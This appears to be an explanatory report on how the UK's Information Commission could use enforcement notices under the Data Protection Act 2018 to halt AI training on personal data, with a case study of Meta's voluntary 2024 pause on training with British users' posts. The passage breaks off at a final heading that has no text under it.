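# Information Commissioner stop-processing orders and pauses of AI training on personal data

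## Personal data, AI training and the British regulator

Data protection law sets out what organisations may do with information about people. In Britain it consists mainly of the UK GDPR, which the country kept after leaving the EU, and the Data Protection Act 2018. The regulator is the ICO, which was the Information Commissioner's Office until 30 September 2026 and has been the Information Commission since. It can fine organisations and issue enforcement notices, which are binding orders that can go as far as forbidding an organisation to process personal data.

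Large AI models learn from text and images by and about real people, so an order to stop processing personal data might apply to their training. Britain has no specific power to halt AI training, which leaves the question of whether its privacy law could be used to do so. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has never publicly used an enforcement notice to stop the training of a large model, but it has obtained halts by asking, most visibly when Meta held off training on British users' posts between June and September 2024. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO says its dealings with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes that "stop data processing until organisations can meet their legal obligations".

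How far such a halt could go depends on how much of a model's development involves personal data.

### What the law covers, and what a developer needs

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if the information is public. A public Facebook post is personal data about its author and about the friend whose birthday it mentions. Information that does not name a person is also personal data if a reader could work out who it describes, such as "the only dentist in the village". A scraped page of tide tables contains no personal data unless it also includes details such as the harbourmaster's name and phone number.

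Processing means doing anything with personal data, including collecting, storing, training on and deleting it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes the same broad view of web scraping, the automated copying of pages in bulk. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) treat collection, storage, organisation and retrieval as processing. The guidelines are a consultation draft and do not bind the ICO, but they interpret an EU law that the British law is based on. Under this definition, a developer who filters names out of scraped pages is processing personal data while the filter runs.

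The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it bears most of the legal duties. A processor acts only on a controller's instructions, though it may decide practical matters such as which hardware to use. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation on responsibility in the AI supply chain, looks at who actually makes the major decisions: what type of data to use, which categories (such as names or social media posts) and which sources (such as Wikipedia or a particular platform). A developer that makes those decisions alone is the controller for collecting the training data and for training the base model on it, and a contract that describes its role differently does not necessarily change that.

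Every controller needs a lawful basis, one of the grounds that the UK GDPR lists for processing personal data. Consent is the familiar one, and it is close to useless for scraping, since nobody can ask the permission of everyone who appears on billions of web pages. A contract with users does not help with people who never signed up. Most AI developers therefore rely on legitimate interests, which comes with a three-part test. Take a company that wants to train a chatbot on public Facebook posts:

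- **Interest.** The company, or someone else, must have a legitimate interest in the processing. Building a useful commercial product can be one.
- **Necessity.** The company must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could get the same result with fewer posts, or with posts stripped of names, it has a problem.
- **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people in the posts must not outweigh the company's interest. A councillor's post about parking charges is easier to justify than a fifteen-year-old's post about being bullied.

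All three parts must be met. The EDPB accepts that safeguards can help with the balancing test. It suggests precise collection criteria, filters to remove certain kinds of data, and excluding sites that clearly oppose scraping or whose structure makes sensitive material likely.

To meet the necessity requirement of its lawful basis, a developer wants to show that it cannot build the model without personal data. If it ever has to argue against a halt, that claim would make it harder to persuade people that its work would survive an order.

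A controller needs an extra legal condition, on top of a lawful basis, to process special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion, politics and sexuality. Suppose a scraper copies a local newspaper's page reporting that a named woman is having chemotherapy. Legitimate interests alone would not be enough. One of the extra conditions covers information that the person has manifestly made public, which might fit her own open blog about her treatment. It is difficult to see how it fits the newspaper's report or a cousin's fundraising page. A scraper working at the scale of the web does not distinguish between these sources. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson compared the expectations that the ICO published for generative AI developers on 8 October 2026 with the EDPB's positions and found broad agreement, with a difference over special category data.

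Finally, people have the right to object when a controller relies on legitimate interests to process their data, and the controller can refuse to stop only on strong grounds. This can work reasonably well for the Facebook user, because the platform can identify the account holder, show them a form, and leave their posts out before training starts. The cancer patient is much worse placed because she probably doesn't know that anyone copied the page. The EDPB acknowledges that scraping often happens without people's knowledge, and accepts that a controller may not have to tell each person individually where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. If the patient does find out, it may be after training, when the page has already slightly changed the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Whether a finished model still contains personal data is disputed.

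### Where personal data enters the making of a model

Training a large language model usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. Much of that collection comes from the web, which supplies the greatest variety of personal data, found in news reports, forum arguments, staff directories, court judgments and obituaries that name the surviving family. The developer has no relationship with most of the people described in them.

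Companies that run social networks have a second supply of training data in their own users' posts. These posts are legally the same sort of material as scraped web pages, but the company can identify the users, notify them and separate British accounts from the rest. This makes it easier for a regulator to limit a halt to its own country's residents. A scraped page often has no reliable sign of where the people on it live.

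People type medical worries and details of their divorces into chatbots, and a developer may want to use those conversations for the next round of training. The ICO treats this as a new purpose that needs its own analysis. In one of its worked scenarios, a business sends customer records to a developer, which uses them for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples) and then runs that model for the business. If the developer is only a processor, it cannot use what people type into the model to improve its own base model unless the business agrees to a transfer under which each company is a separate controller. If the two companies were joint controllers of the fine-tuning, the developer becomes a separate controller for the later training, and they need a data-sharing arrangement. One model family can therefore involve several controllers, and a regulator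 would have to work out which company was responsible for the particular processing it wanted to stop.

Personal data can enter AI training through human feedback as well as through more obvious routes, such as fine-tuning on customer records. In training with human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The prompts may come from real conversations and include any personal data the users entered. The ratings are also data about the raters if the developer records who chose what.

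Other training material contains much less:

- **Code.** Most of a program is instructions to a computer. Public code collections do carry authors' names and email addresses, in comments and in the history of changes, but a developer can remove a good deal of that without making the code less useful.
- **Mathematics.** Problems, solutions and proofs rarely concern anybody. What remains is largely the names of authors.
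- **Synthetic data.** This is artificially generated material, often text that one model writes for another to learn from. The EDPB recommends considering it before any scraping, and replacing some or all of the real data with it afterwards where that is feasible. It is not automatically clean, because a model that learned from personal data can reproduce some of it, and an invented anecdote about a real person is still about that person.
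- **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (by running tests on the code, for instance, or by passing a proof through a proof checker), and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model mostly learns from its own attempts. If the tasks involve a real company's inbox, though, the personal data is back.

The ICO acknowledges that a developer may not have used personal data to train its model. That is hard to imagine for a general-purpose chatbot, which people expect to know who the prime minister is, but it is realistic for particular stages of a training run. An order that forbids only the processing of personal data would not affect those stages. Developers seldom publish how much of a run each kind of material takes up, so outsiders can only estimate how much training an order would stop.

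### From one commissioner to a board

For most of its history the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was a corporation sole, meaning that the office-holder was the legal body. The Information Commissioner held all of its statutory powers. Staff did the work under delegated authority, but the Commissioner was ultimately responsible for any order against a company.

The *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), which became law in June 2025, abolishes the office of Commissioner and transfers its functions to a new body corporate, the Information Commission. According to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by DCMS, the culture and media department that now sponsors the regulator, the functions passed on 30 September 2026 to a board whose executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions. The regulator's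 powers did not change. A statutory instrument made in March 2026, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision)* (2026), replaced "Commissioner" with "Commission" in many sections of the Data Protection Act, including section 149 on enforcement notices, which contains the power to stop processing. The regulator has kept the initials ICO, and the cover of its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), carries the name "Information Commission's Office".

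The office of Commissioner was already vacant by the time of the transfer. John Edwards, the last person to hold it, had stepped back from his duties on 26 February 2026 during an independent investigation into his conduct at work. On 10 June, the ICO (2026) announced that the investigation was over and that it was making temporary changes to its governance. Edwards resigned with immediate effect on 19 June, the first information commissioner to do so. *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation had found "a case to answer", and that Edwards admitted to attempts at humour that had caused offence but disagreed with how the investigation was conducted. Published accounts do not connect his departure with AI.

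According to the ICO, Paul Arnold, the deputy commissioner, had taken on Edwards's responsibilities and kept them through the vacancy. He then became interim chief executive of the new body. The other seven board members, named in the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026), are part-time outsiders on three-year terms. Markson (2026), in *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*, says the structure resembles that of Britain's financial and competition regulators and gives short biographies of the seven, who include a former deputy chair of the communications regulator Ofcom, a former member of IBM's global leadership team and a former intellectual property partner at a law firm. None of the biographies mentions AI research or a career in data protection.

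The board still seems to have no chair. Applications closed on 19 August, recruitment was continuing at the end of September, and DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026), dated 26 November, describes the board as the seven non-executives and an interim chief executive. The review, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan KC, covers culture, accountability and governance and should report in the first quarter of 2027.

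It is hard to know whether a board will be more willing than a single commissioner to confront a large AI company. Sharing responsibility gives some protection against pressure on one individual, but it also lets more people argue for delay. Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, in *The ICO at a turning point*, think the new structure could change how the regulator sets priorities and chooses enforcement action, but they don't predict a direction. The figures they take from the ICO's last annual report show that it seldom issues formal orders. In 2025/26 it issued eight fines under the UK GDPR, worth about £32.4 million in total, and two enforcement notices. Only 2% of the data breaches that organisations reported to it led to a formal investigation, while 91% ended with informal advice. Complaints from the public almost doubled to 76,743, and the ICO assessed and answered 27.4% of them within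 90 days. If it ordered a company to stop training a large model, it would do so with that caseload and with very few recent orders of any kind to build on.

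## How an order to stop processing works

Under section 149 of the Data Protection Act 2018, an enforcement notice can require a person to take certain steps, refrain from certain steps, or both. An order to halt AI training would be a requirement to refrain.

The Act gives fairly little detail on how the ICO should run a case. Most of the practical detail comes from the ICO's *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance*, a draft dated 31 October 2025. The new text is meant to give organisations more detail than the existing statutory guidance, which is in a Regulatory Action Policy from November 2018 (ICO, *Enforcement procedural guidance consultation*). The ICO was still promising the updated guidance in early 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. The ICO can depart from its own guidance if it has good reasons and explains them,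 so a period set only in the draft is less binding than one set in the Act.

### The failures that permit a notice

Before it gives a notice, the ICO must be satisfied that someone "has failed, or is failing" to meet a duty on the list in section 149. Four groups of duties matter to an AI developer:

- **The principles of processing.** These include having a lawful basis, meeting the extra condition for special category data, and using no more data than the purpose needs. A developer that loses the argument over legitimate interests has failed here.
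- **People's rights.** A platform that ignored objections from its users, or never told them about the training, would be in this group.
- **The controller's own precautions.** Examples are security, record-keeping and the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that a controller must complete before it starts high-risk processing.
- **Transfers abroad.** Sending British users' posts to a data centre in another country has its own rules.

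The rest of the list has little to do with training. It covers certain duties to report data breaches, failures by bodies that certify organisations or monitor codes of conduct, and unpaid data protection fees.

The wording covers past and present failures but not future ones. If a company has only announced plans for processing that would probably break the law, the ICO can give it a warning, which is a separate and weaker power. This limit matters less for AI training because a developer usually collects its data well before training on it, and collection is processing. If the collection was unlawful, the failure already exists when the training run begins.

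Section 149 also limits a notice to a controller to requirements that the ICO considers appropriate for remedying the failure. Suppose a developer has a sound lawful basis but never wrote an impact assessment. The obvious remedy is to write one, so the ICO could probably justify a halt until the developer had done so, but it would have trouble justifying a permanent ban.

The Act gives stronger protection to processing for journalism, academic work, art and literature, which it calls the special purposes. Before the ICO can use a notice against such processing, a formal determination about the data must take effect and a court must give permission. The court has to be satisfied that the ICO has reason to suspect a failure of substantial public importance. A university group training a model for research might well claim this protection. A company selling a chatbot has a much weaker claim,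 though even a losing argument could take some time to resolve.

### What a ban can cover

When the ICO considers giving a controller a notice, it must ask whether the failure has caused, or is likely to cause, anyone damage or distress, but it can give the notice without finding either. In its draft, the ICO reserves the right to act on limited evidence of harm, or none, if that is reasonable and proportionate. It counts psychological harm, discrimination and loss of dignity as well as financial loss, and it lists loss of control over personal data among the less tangible harms. It also accepts that a small effect on each of a very large number of people can add up to a high degree of damage. The complaint against web scraping is roughly of this kind, because a training set includes a great many people, few of whom could point to an injury.

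Section 150 then sets out the power to ban. The ICO may ban all processing of personal data, or only processing of a particular description, which it can frame by the type of data, the purpose or manner of the processing, or the time when it takes place. Applied to a company that trains on social media posts, the choices might look like this:

- **All processing.** The company could not handle any personal data. Read literally, this would stop it from running its payroll.
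- **By type of data.** The company could not process posts from accounts belonging to under-18s.
- **By purpose.** The company could go on showing posts to users, but could not use them to train generative models.
- **By manner.** The company could not collect posts with an automated scraper.
- **By time.** The company could not process the posts before a certain date.

The ICO can combine these requirements, and probably would in an order against a developer. It acknowledges that a ban on processing may be far more onerous than other requirements. It has committed to choosing the least onerous measure when several would be equally effective, and to weighing the effect on the company against the aims of the law. It must also consider other statutory factors, such as the desirability of promoting innovation. If a working objection form would fix the problem, the ICO would therefore have to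 explain why it wanted a ban instead.

The first notice under the Act shows how the drafting can go wrong. In July 2018 the ICO ordered AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that worked on political campaigns, to stop processing personal data of UK or EU citizens that it had obtained "from UK political organisations or otherwise" for data analytics, political campaigning or any other advertising purpose. The notice attracted almost no attention because the ICO had left it off its enforcement page and attached it to a report on data analytics in politics. Mishcon de Reya's *First UK enforcement action under GDPR and the new Data Protection Act* (2018) criticised the terms as very wide and arguably imprecise. It was unclear what "or otherwise" covered, and whether the company had to erase the data, since merely storing it is processing. The law firm also noted that serving a notice on a company outside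 Britain was unusual. AggregateIQ appealed, and in October 2018 the ICO replaced the order with a much narrower one about erasing data the company still held on people in the UK.

An order to "stop processing posts for AI" would raise the same questions about whether the developer must delete its copy of the data or may keep it while it contests the order, and whether filtering the data to remove the posts would breach the order. The ICO can avoid most of these questions by naming the activity it wants to stop and dealing with storage separately.

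In February 2024, the ICO gave Serco Leisure and several associated leisure trusts three months to stop processing biometric data for attendance checks and to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep. They had been using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record when more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres arrived and left. The ICO found that they had not shown this was necessary when they could have used ID cards or fobs, and that staff had no clear way to opt out. Of the early cases, this one is the closest to a usable template for AI training, because the order covered a specific kind of data and purpose, left the rest of the business alone and dealt with the stored data. Deletion was easier for Serco than it would be for an AI developer, however, because a developer that has finished training cannot remove one person's posts from a model's weights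 the way Serco could delete a table of fingerprints.

Section 151 adds powers over inaccurate data. If the ICO orders a controller to correct or erase an inaccurate record, it may also order the controller to correct or erase opinions that appear to be based on it. It may also order the controller to tell third parties that received the data, if this is reasonably practicable, and must take into account how many there are. These provisions suit credit files and personnel records quite well, but they are awkward to apply to a chatbot that gives a false account of someone's life, especially if thousands of people have downloaded the model.

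### From first inquiry to final notice

The ICO often starts with informal questions, which it doesn't count as an investigation. An investigation opens when the ICO sends the company a letter saying so. The ICO then has several ways to compel evidence.

An information notice is a formal demand for information or documents. If the recipient doesn't comply, the ICO can ask a court to order it to. An assessment notice requires a controller or processor to let the ICO assess whether it is complying with data protection law (*Part 6 Enforcement*, 2018). The assessment can include entry to the organisation's premises.

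The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO use an assessment notice to require the company to pay for a report by an ICO-approved outside expert. The company typically has 28 days to nominate someone, and the ICO can appoint its own choice if it rejects the nominee. One reason the ICO gives for requiring a report is technical complexity that calls for skills it does not have available at the time, which seems likely to apply to a dispute over what went into a training set of several trillion words.

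The ICO has also been able to use interview notices since 5 February 2026. These require an individual to attend and answer questions. The ICO can give one only when it suspects a breach of the law or an offence under the Act. It can summon people who work for or manage the company, and people who used to, such as an engineer who has left an AI laboratory. The interviewee may bring a lawyer, though the ICO's draft excludes any lawyer who is also acting for the company. Knowingly making a false statement on a material point is an offence.

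If a company refuses to comply with an assessment notice, section 154 and its schedule let the ICO apply to a judge for a warrant to enter and inspect premises. The ICO can also apply without a prior refusal if it has reasonable grounds to suspect both a failure and that it will find evidence at the address. This includes evidence it can view using equipment on the premises, which could matter for a developer whose London staff work on computers in another country.

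The ICO cannot demand a company's legal advice about data protection, but it can sometimes demand privileged advice about other areas of law. It might therefore obtain a memo on copyright in scraped books more easily than a memo on whether the scraping had a lawful basis.

Once it has its evidence, the ICO generally sends the company a preliminary enforcement notice, though the Act doesn't require it to. The notice sets out the ICO's provisional findings and the steps it proposes to require. The company usually has 21 days to comment in writing, and the ICO may allow longer if the case is complex or the proposed requirements are onerous. A ban on training a large model would probably qualify on both grounds. The ICO doesn't normally offer a hearing at this stage, but it is more willing to if the company can show that the order would affect it severely. The ICO never publishes a preliminary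 notice and usually doesn't disclose that one exists, but it may do so if it thinks the public interest requires it.

A senior official then decides whether the evidence shows a failure on the balance of probabilities, meaning that one is more likely than not. The final notice must state what the company has failed to do, give the ICO's reasons and explain the rights of appeal. The ICO normally announces a final notice and publishes a copy with confidential details removed. It may choose not to publish where, for example, national security is at stake, so the absence of a published order against an AI developer is strong but not conclusive evidence that none exists.

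### Appeals and urgent notices

A company has 28 days from the date the ICO sends the notice to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. In an ordinary notice, the ICO cannot require compliance within those 28 days. If the company appeals, it need not comply with the requirement under appeal until the tribunal decides the appeal or the company withdraws it.

A company can delay an ordinary ban by appealing, without having to persuade a judge that the delay is justified. This is the most important rule in the Act for anyone hoping to stop a training run.

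The tribunal can look at the facts again. It must allow the appeal, or substitute a different notice, if it finds the order unlawful or thinks the ICO should have used its discretion differently. The company carries the burden of proof, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2024 in a case about Doorstep Dispensaree, a pharmacy supplier.

The case of the credit reference company Experian shows how long a dispute over an order can take and how much the order can be narrowed. In October 2020, after a two-year investigation, the ICO ordered Experian to change how it used data on almost every adult in Britain for marketing. The notice gave Experian up to nine months to tell people what it was doing with their data and to stop some of the uses. Experian appealed. In February 2023, 28 months after the notice, the tribunal replaced the order with a much narrower one, mainly about informing people whose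 data Experian had taken from public sources. It concluded that the ICO had misunderstood how the processing affected people and had therefore misjudged what was proportionate. The ICO appealed and lost in April 2024.

AI developers would similarly argue that the regulator has overestimated the harm. Even if they eventually lost, a 28-month delay would be long enough to finish and release a model.

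The ICO can shorten this delay under section 150(8) of the Act by stating in the notice that, in its opinion, the company must comply urgently, and giving its reasons. The 28-day wait then does not apply, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The ICO must still allow at least 24 hours from when it gives the notice. It can make some requirements in a notice urgent and leave others on the ordinary timetable.

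Under section 164 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the company can separately apply to the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session) to remove the urgency from some or all of the requirements, or to change the deadline. The court's decision is final, but it covers only how soon the company must comply, and the tribunal still decides whether the company broke the law. If the court removes the urgency, an appeal suspends the ban as usual. Section 164 doesn't suspend the notice while the court considers the application, so a company with 24 hours to comply would want its application heard the same day.

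The table compares the two timetables using invented dates. It assumes that the ICO has finished investigating by 1 February 2027 and that, in the ordinary case, the ICO takes four weeks to consider the company's comments. The Act sets no deadline for that step.

| Date | Ordinary notice | Urgent notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027, 10 am | ICO sends a preliminary notice | ICO gives the final notice, with no preliminary one |
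| 2 February, 10 am | | Earliest time the ban can bind |
| 22 February | Time for written comments ends | |
| 1 March | | Last day to appeal; an appeal does not suspend the ban |
| 22 March | ICO gives the final notice | |
| 19 April | Last day to appeal; without an appeal, the ban can bind when the day ends | |
| July 2029 | Tribunal rules, if the appeal takes as long as Experian's | Ban still in force, unless the ICO, the court or the tribunal has lifted it |

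The gap is therefore one day against eleven weeks if nobody appeals, and one day against well over two years if the company does.

In the draft, the ICO considers an urgent notice appropriate when the company has more likely than not broken the law and urgent action is reasonably necessary to protect people from serious damage or distress that is happening now or is likely soon. It is more inclined to issue one if the requirement is less onerous or lasts a limited time. It gives extra weight to children's data and to a clear imbalance of power between the company and the people concerned.

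A ban on training only partly fits this test. It is difficult to identify anyone who will suffer serious distress next week because a developer is training a model on their old forum posts. But waiting could defeat the purpose of the order, since the developer cannot easily undo the training once it has finished. That seems a reasonable argument for a short halt, especially if the data comes from children or includes medical records, but it is a weaker argument for stopping a whole training run indefinitely with a day's notice.

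A company can also try to end an order by fixing the problem. Under section 153, it may ask the ICO to cancel or vary the notice once the period for appealing has passed. It must argue that circumstances have changed, so that it no longer needs to comply with some part of the notice to remedy the failure. A developer that had removed the disputed posts from its training data would have an obvious case for resuming training. If the ICO refuses, the company can appeal. The ICO can also cancel or vary a notice on its own initiative at any time.

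### What happens to a company that disobeys

A company that ignores an enforcement notice risks a fine. Section 157 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* sets the maximum at £17.5 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 4% limit is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds £437.5 million, as it does at any large technology company. A company with a turnover of £50 billion could be fined up to £2 billion.

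The same ceiling applies to ignoring an information, assessment or interview notice. For an individual who doesn't count as a business, the maximum is a flat £17.5 million, so in theory an engineer who refused to attend an interview could be fined that much. The ICO would have to justify the amount as proportionate, so a fine that large seems very unlikely. A lower ceiling of £8.7 million or 2% of turnover applies to some of the underlying breaches of data protection law, but never to defying a notice.

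Fines also take time. The ICO must first send a notice of intent and allow at least 21 days for comments, though it usually allows about four weeks. It then has six months from the notice of intent to impose the fine or confirm that it won't, and longer if it cannot reasonably finish by then. The company gets at least 28 days to pay, and can appeal against both the fine and the amount. A company determined to finish a training run could in principle keep training throughout this process and treat the fine as a cost. The ICO has partly anticipated this tactic, since it looks particularly at whether a company gained an advantage from disobeying when it decides how to respond. A company might still accept a fine as large as 4% of worldwide turnover if it believed a few more months of training would be decisive.

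### How often the ICO gives notices

Alongside two enforcement notices, the ICO issued eight fines under the UK GDPR in 2025/26, mostly for matters other than AI. Bishop and colleagues list fines of £14.47 million against Reddit over children's data and £14 million against Capita, an outsourcing company, over a cyber-attack. Together these make up nearly nine-tenths of the year's total. The smallest fine on their list is £18,000, against Birthlink, a Scottish charity, in a case about the security of paper records.

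The ICO issued notices more readily under the separate rules on electronic marketing, which cover things like nuisance calls and spam texts. In the same year, it issued ten notices under those rules and ten fines totalling £1.445 million. Those cases tend to involve smaller companies and simpler facts than a dispute over training a model on web data.

The new board has continued to use the power. In *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*, Muncaster (2026) reported that the Metropolitan Police had received a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings connected with Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime. The report appeared in mid-October, about two weeks after the change of regulator.

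## Meta's 2024 pause and resumption in Britain

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, waited three months in 2024 without ever receiving an enforcement notice from the ICO over AI training.

### From the first notices to the pause

Meta began telling people in Europe about its plans on 22 May 2024. By 10 June it had sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails, each with a link to an objection form, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), a post for Meta's privacy policy team. *Complaint to the ICO about Meta*, by the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, says British users received an email at the end of May about a new privacy policy due to take effect on 26 June. That gave them about four weeks to object.

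Meta wanted to train on adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions. It excluded private messages with friends and family and anything from the accounts of under-18s. Fratta expected the company to use people's chats with businesses and with its AI features later, however. If someone objected before training began, Meta would leave their data out of that round and all later ones. A later objection would cover only data that Meta had not yet used for training.

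ITPro's *Meta delays plans to train AI using European user data* reported that the Austrian privacy group noyb had filed complaints in 11 European countries, asking regulators to stop the change before it took effect. Britain was not one of the 11, but British users had taken their own concerns to the ICO. On 14 June Meta announced that it would delay the change in both the EU and Britain. The ICO published its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) the same day. In it, Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, said he was pleased that Meta had responded to "our request to pause and review" the plans.

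In an update to his post, Fratta instead blamed Meta's pause on a request from the Irish regulator, acting for its EU counterparts, and called it a step backwards for European innovation. He mentioned the ICO only in the last sentence, writing that the delay would "also" let Meta deal with specific requests from the ICO before it started training. The Irish regulator has no authority over British data, so Meta could have gone ahead in Britain alone. It may not have wanted to, because it was preparing one launch for the whole of Europe and could no longer launch in most of it. The ICO's request probably contributed to the pause, but nobody outside Meta and the ICO can tell whether it would have been enough without the Irish one.

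"Pause" is also slightly misleading, because Meta seems to have postponed training it had not yet begun. Fratta's update referred to a delay "ahead of starting the training", although SiliconANGLE's *Meta to resume training AI models on UK users’ Facebook and Instagram* (2024) described Meta as having stopped an existing practice.

### Meta's case for using the posts

Meta relied on legitimate interests, which it considered the most suitable lawful basis for using public data at the scale AI training requires. Fratta argued that a model looks for patterns in what people write, such as colloquial phrases and local references, and does not work as a database of individuals. He also argued that European users would get a worse product from models that had learned nothing from them. Meta's *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024), published when the company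 resumed in September, made the same point about British culture, history and idiom.

The cultural argument has some force, because people write differently on Facebook than in newspapers, but it is harder to use it to meet the necessity part of the legitimate interests test. The open web already contains a great deal of British writing, and Meta had built strong models without its users' posts. It released two Llama 3 language models in April 2024, and their documentation states that neither the pre-training nor the fine-tuning data included Meta user data (Meta, 2024). Meta would presumably reply that it needed the posts to build a good product for British users, which is a narrower claim than needing them to build a model at all. Whether that is enough depends on how much the posts improve the product, and Meta published no measurements of this.

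Meta also complained that it had been more open than its rivals. Fratta wrote that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, and that Meta's objection form took three clicks to reach and had fewer fields than other companies' forms. The complaint has some merit. The ICO had written to both rivals asking how they processed personal data for generative AI, but neither is known to have paused in Britain as a result. A regulator can seek to postpone training that a company announces a month ahead, but not training that a company has already quietly finished.

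### The return to training in September

On Friday 13 September 2024, Meta announced that it would begin training on British adults' public content "over the coming months" and start sending notifications the following week. The company had made the objection form simpler and easier to find, and it promised to honour all the objections it had already received without contacting the objectors again.

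The ICO (2024) confirmed that objecting had become simpler and added that users would have a longer window to object, though it did not say how long. The longer window was an improvement because a late objection could achieve little. Otherwise the plan was much the same as in June. Meta still relied on legitimate interests and used people's posts unless they objected.

Meta and the ICO described the legal position differently. Meta welcomed the ICO's guidance, which it described as "supporting Meta's implementation" of legitimate interests. The ICO said that it had not given regulatory approval for the processing, and that Meta was responsible for ensuring and demonstrating that it complied with the law. The statements are compatible if the ICO had accepted only that legitimate interests can be a valid basis for this kind of training, without deciding whether Meta's own use passed the test.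 The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless thought the ICO appeared willing to allow AI training on the basis of legitimate interests, with a chance to opt out, rather than insist on consent.

This arrangement left Meta with some legal risk, because the ICO had promised only to monitor what the company did next and could in principle still have found the training unlawful after it started.

### The demand for a binding order

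On 16 July 2024, a month into the pause, Open Rights Group (2024) complained to the ICO on behalf of five Facebook and Instagram users. It argued that Meta's promise to wait was not legally binding, so the company could resume at any time. It asked the ICO to investigate, issue an immediate binding order against the processing, prohibit the use of personal data for undefined "artificial intelligence technology" without opt-in consent, and fine the company.

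Much of the 42-page complaint concerns that undefined phrase. Data protection law requires a controller to collect and use data for specified purposes. Open Rights Group argued that AI is a means and not a purpose, and that Meta's wording would cover anything from photo filters to credit ranking and military drones. It also objected that Meta set no limit on the age of the posts, and that the exception for private messages did not seem to cover closed groups or chats with businesses.

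Its account of the opt-out was very different from Fratta's. The email's subject line gave no hint of AI or the right to object, and the email had no button linking to the form. Some people had to return to the email and click the link again. The form asked for information the group considered irrelevant, and a separate form covered data Meta had obtained from third parties. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a form can be three clicks away and still be hard to find if the email doesn't mention it. The ICO's later emphasis on a simpler route suggests that it saw some merit in this part of the complaint.

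The group assumed that more than 50 million people were affected, based on about 49 million British Facebook users and nearly 38 million on Instagram, many of whom use both.

The demand for an immediate ban faced a legal difficulty because in July Meta had not started training on British posts. The complaint cited Article 58(2) of the UK GDPR, which lists the regulator's corrective powers, but the ICO can impose a ban under it only through an enforcement notice, which requires a past or present failure. The ICO could more easily have given a formal warning about the planned processing, which Open Rights Group also requested. It might also have been able to order changes to the emails and the form, since any failure there had already happened. Once Meta began training on the posts, timing was no longer an obstacle to a ban, but the ICO would still have had to show that the processing broke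 the law.

No such notice is publicly known. The ICO normally publishes final enforcement notices, and its statements mention only a request. After Meta's September announcement, Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users* called on the regulator to justify refusing to issue a binding order and complained that the regulator had not replied. The group also claimed that Meta had expanded its plans to include comments, but this appears to be a mistake, since Fratta's post of 10 June had already listed public comments.

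O’Callaghan (2024), the ICO's head of public affairs, replied on 25 September in *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI*. He wrote that the regulator had taken note of the complaint to inform its work, and repeated that it had not approved the processing. He was confident in the "ongoing regulatory approach" because Meta had already made changes at the ICO's request, and he offered a meeting. He did not explain why the ICO had decided against an order or answer the argument that Meta needed consent.

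delli Santi (2024), in *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK*, found this inadequate. He was one of the five complainants and works for Open Rights Group. In his view, the ICO had avoided both of the decisions that could have caused it trouble. An order might have led to an expensive appeal, while formal approval would have committed it to a reading of legitimate interests that could turn out to conflict with the EU's. A company can appeal against an enforcement notice, he pointed out, but a member of the public has no comparable way to challenge a decision not to give one.

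That difference in appeal rights gives the ICO a reason to prefer requests. A more favourable explanation is that a request got users a better form and more time within three months, whereas the ICO's order against Experian was still in litigation after three years. But the request never sought what Open Rights Group was asking for. If the law requires consent for this training, a better objection form would not meet that requirement.

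### What the ICO would not disclose

The correspondence could show what the ICO asked for and whether it threatened an order. At least two people requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see public bodies' records.

One of them asked for the ICO's letters to Meta about its plans, Meta's confirmation of the pause, and any letters about WhatsApp data. The ICO's *IC-313521-W6Q9* (2024), a disclosure log entry dated 12 July, gives the outcome as "Information not held" without explaining why, and notes that the ICO later reviewed how it had handled the request. The ICO may have made its request to Meta in a meeting or by telephone.

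The second person asked on 20 September for all correspondence with Meta on the subject since 1 May, together with minutes of meetings and internal messages. This time the ICO (2024) accepted that it held relevant information but withheld it. It gave two grounds in its answer of 11 October:

- **Harm to its regulatory work.** The ICO argued that companies would be less candid with it if they expected it to publish their discussions. This exemption requires a public interest test, and the ICO decided that the interest in secrecy was greater.
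- **Confidentiality.** The Data Protection Act makes it a criminal offence for the ICO's staff to disclose confidential information about a business without lawful authority. The ICO said that Meta had supplied its information in confidence.

The answer did show that Meta had approached the ICO on its own initiative, so the regulator had never sent it an opening letter like the ones to OpenAI and Google, which it had already published. The exemption cited as the first ground protects the work of finding out whether someone has broken the law. In October, a month after Meta announced that it was resuming, the ICO apparently still regarded the company's compliance as an open question.

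A voluntary pause is harder for outsiders to assess than an enforcement notice because less about it is public. For Meta's pause, the public has only a few short statements from two organisations that both had an interest in making it look good.

### What the pause delayed

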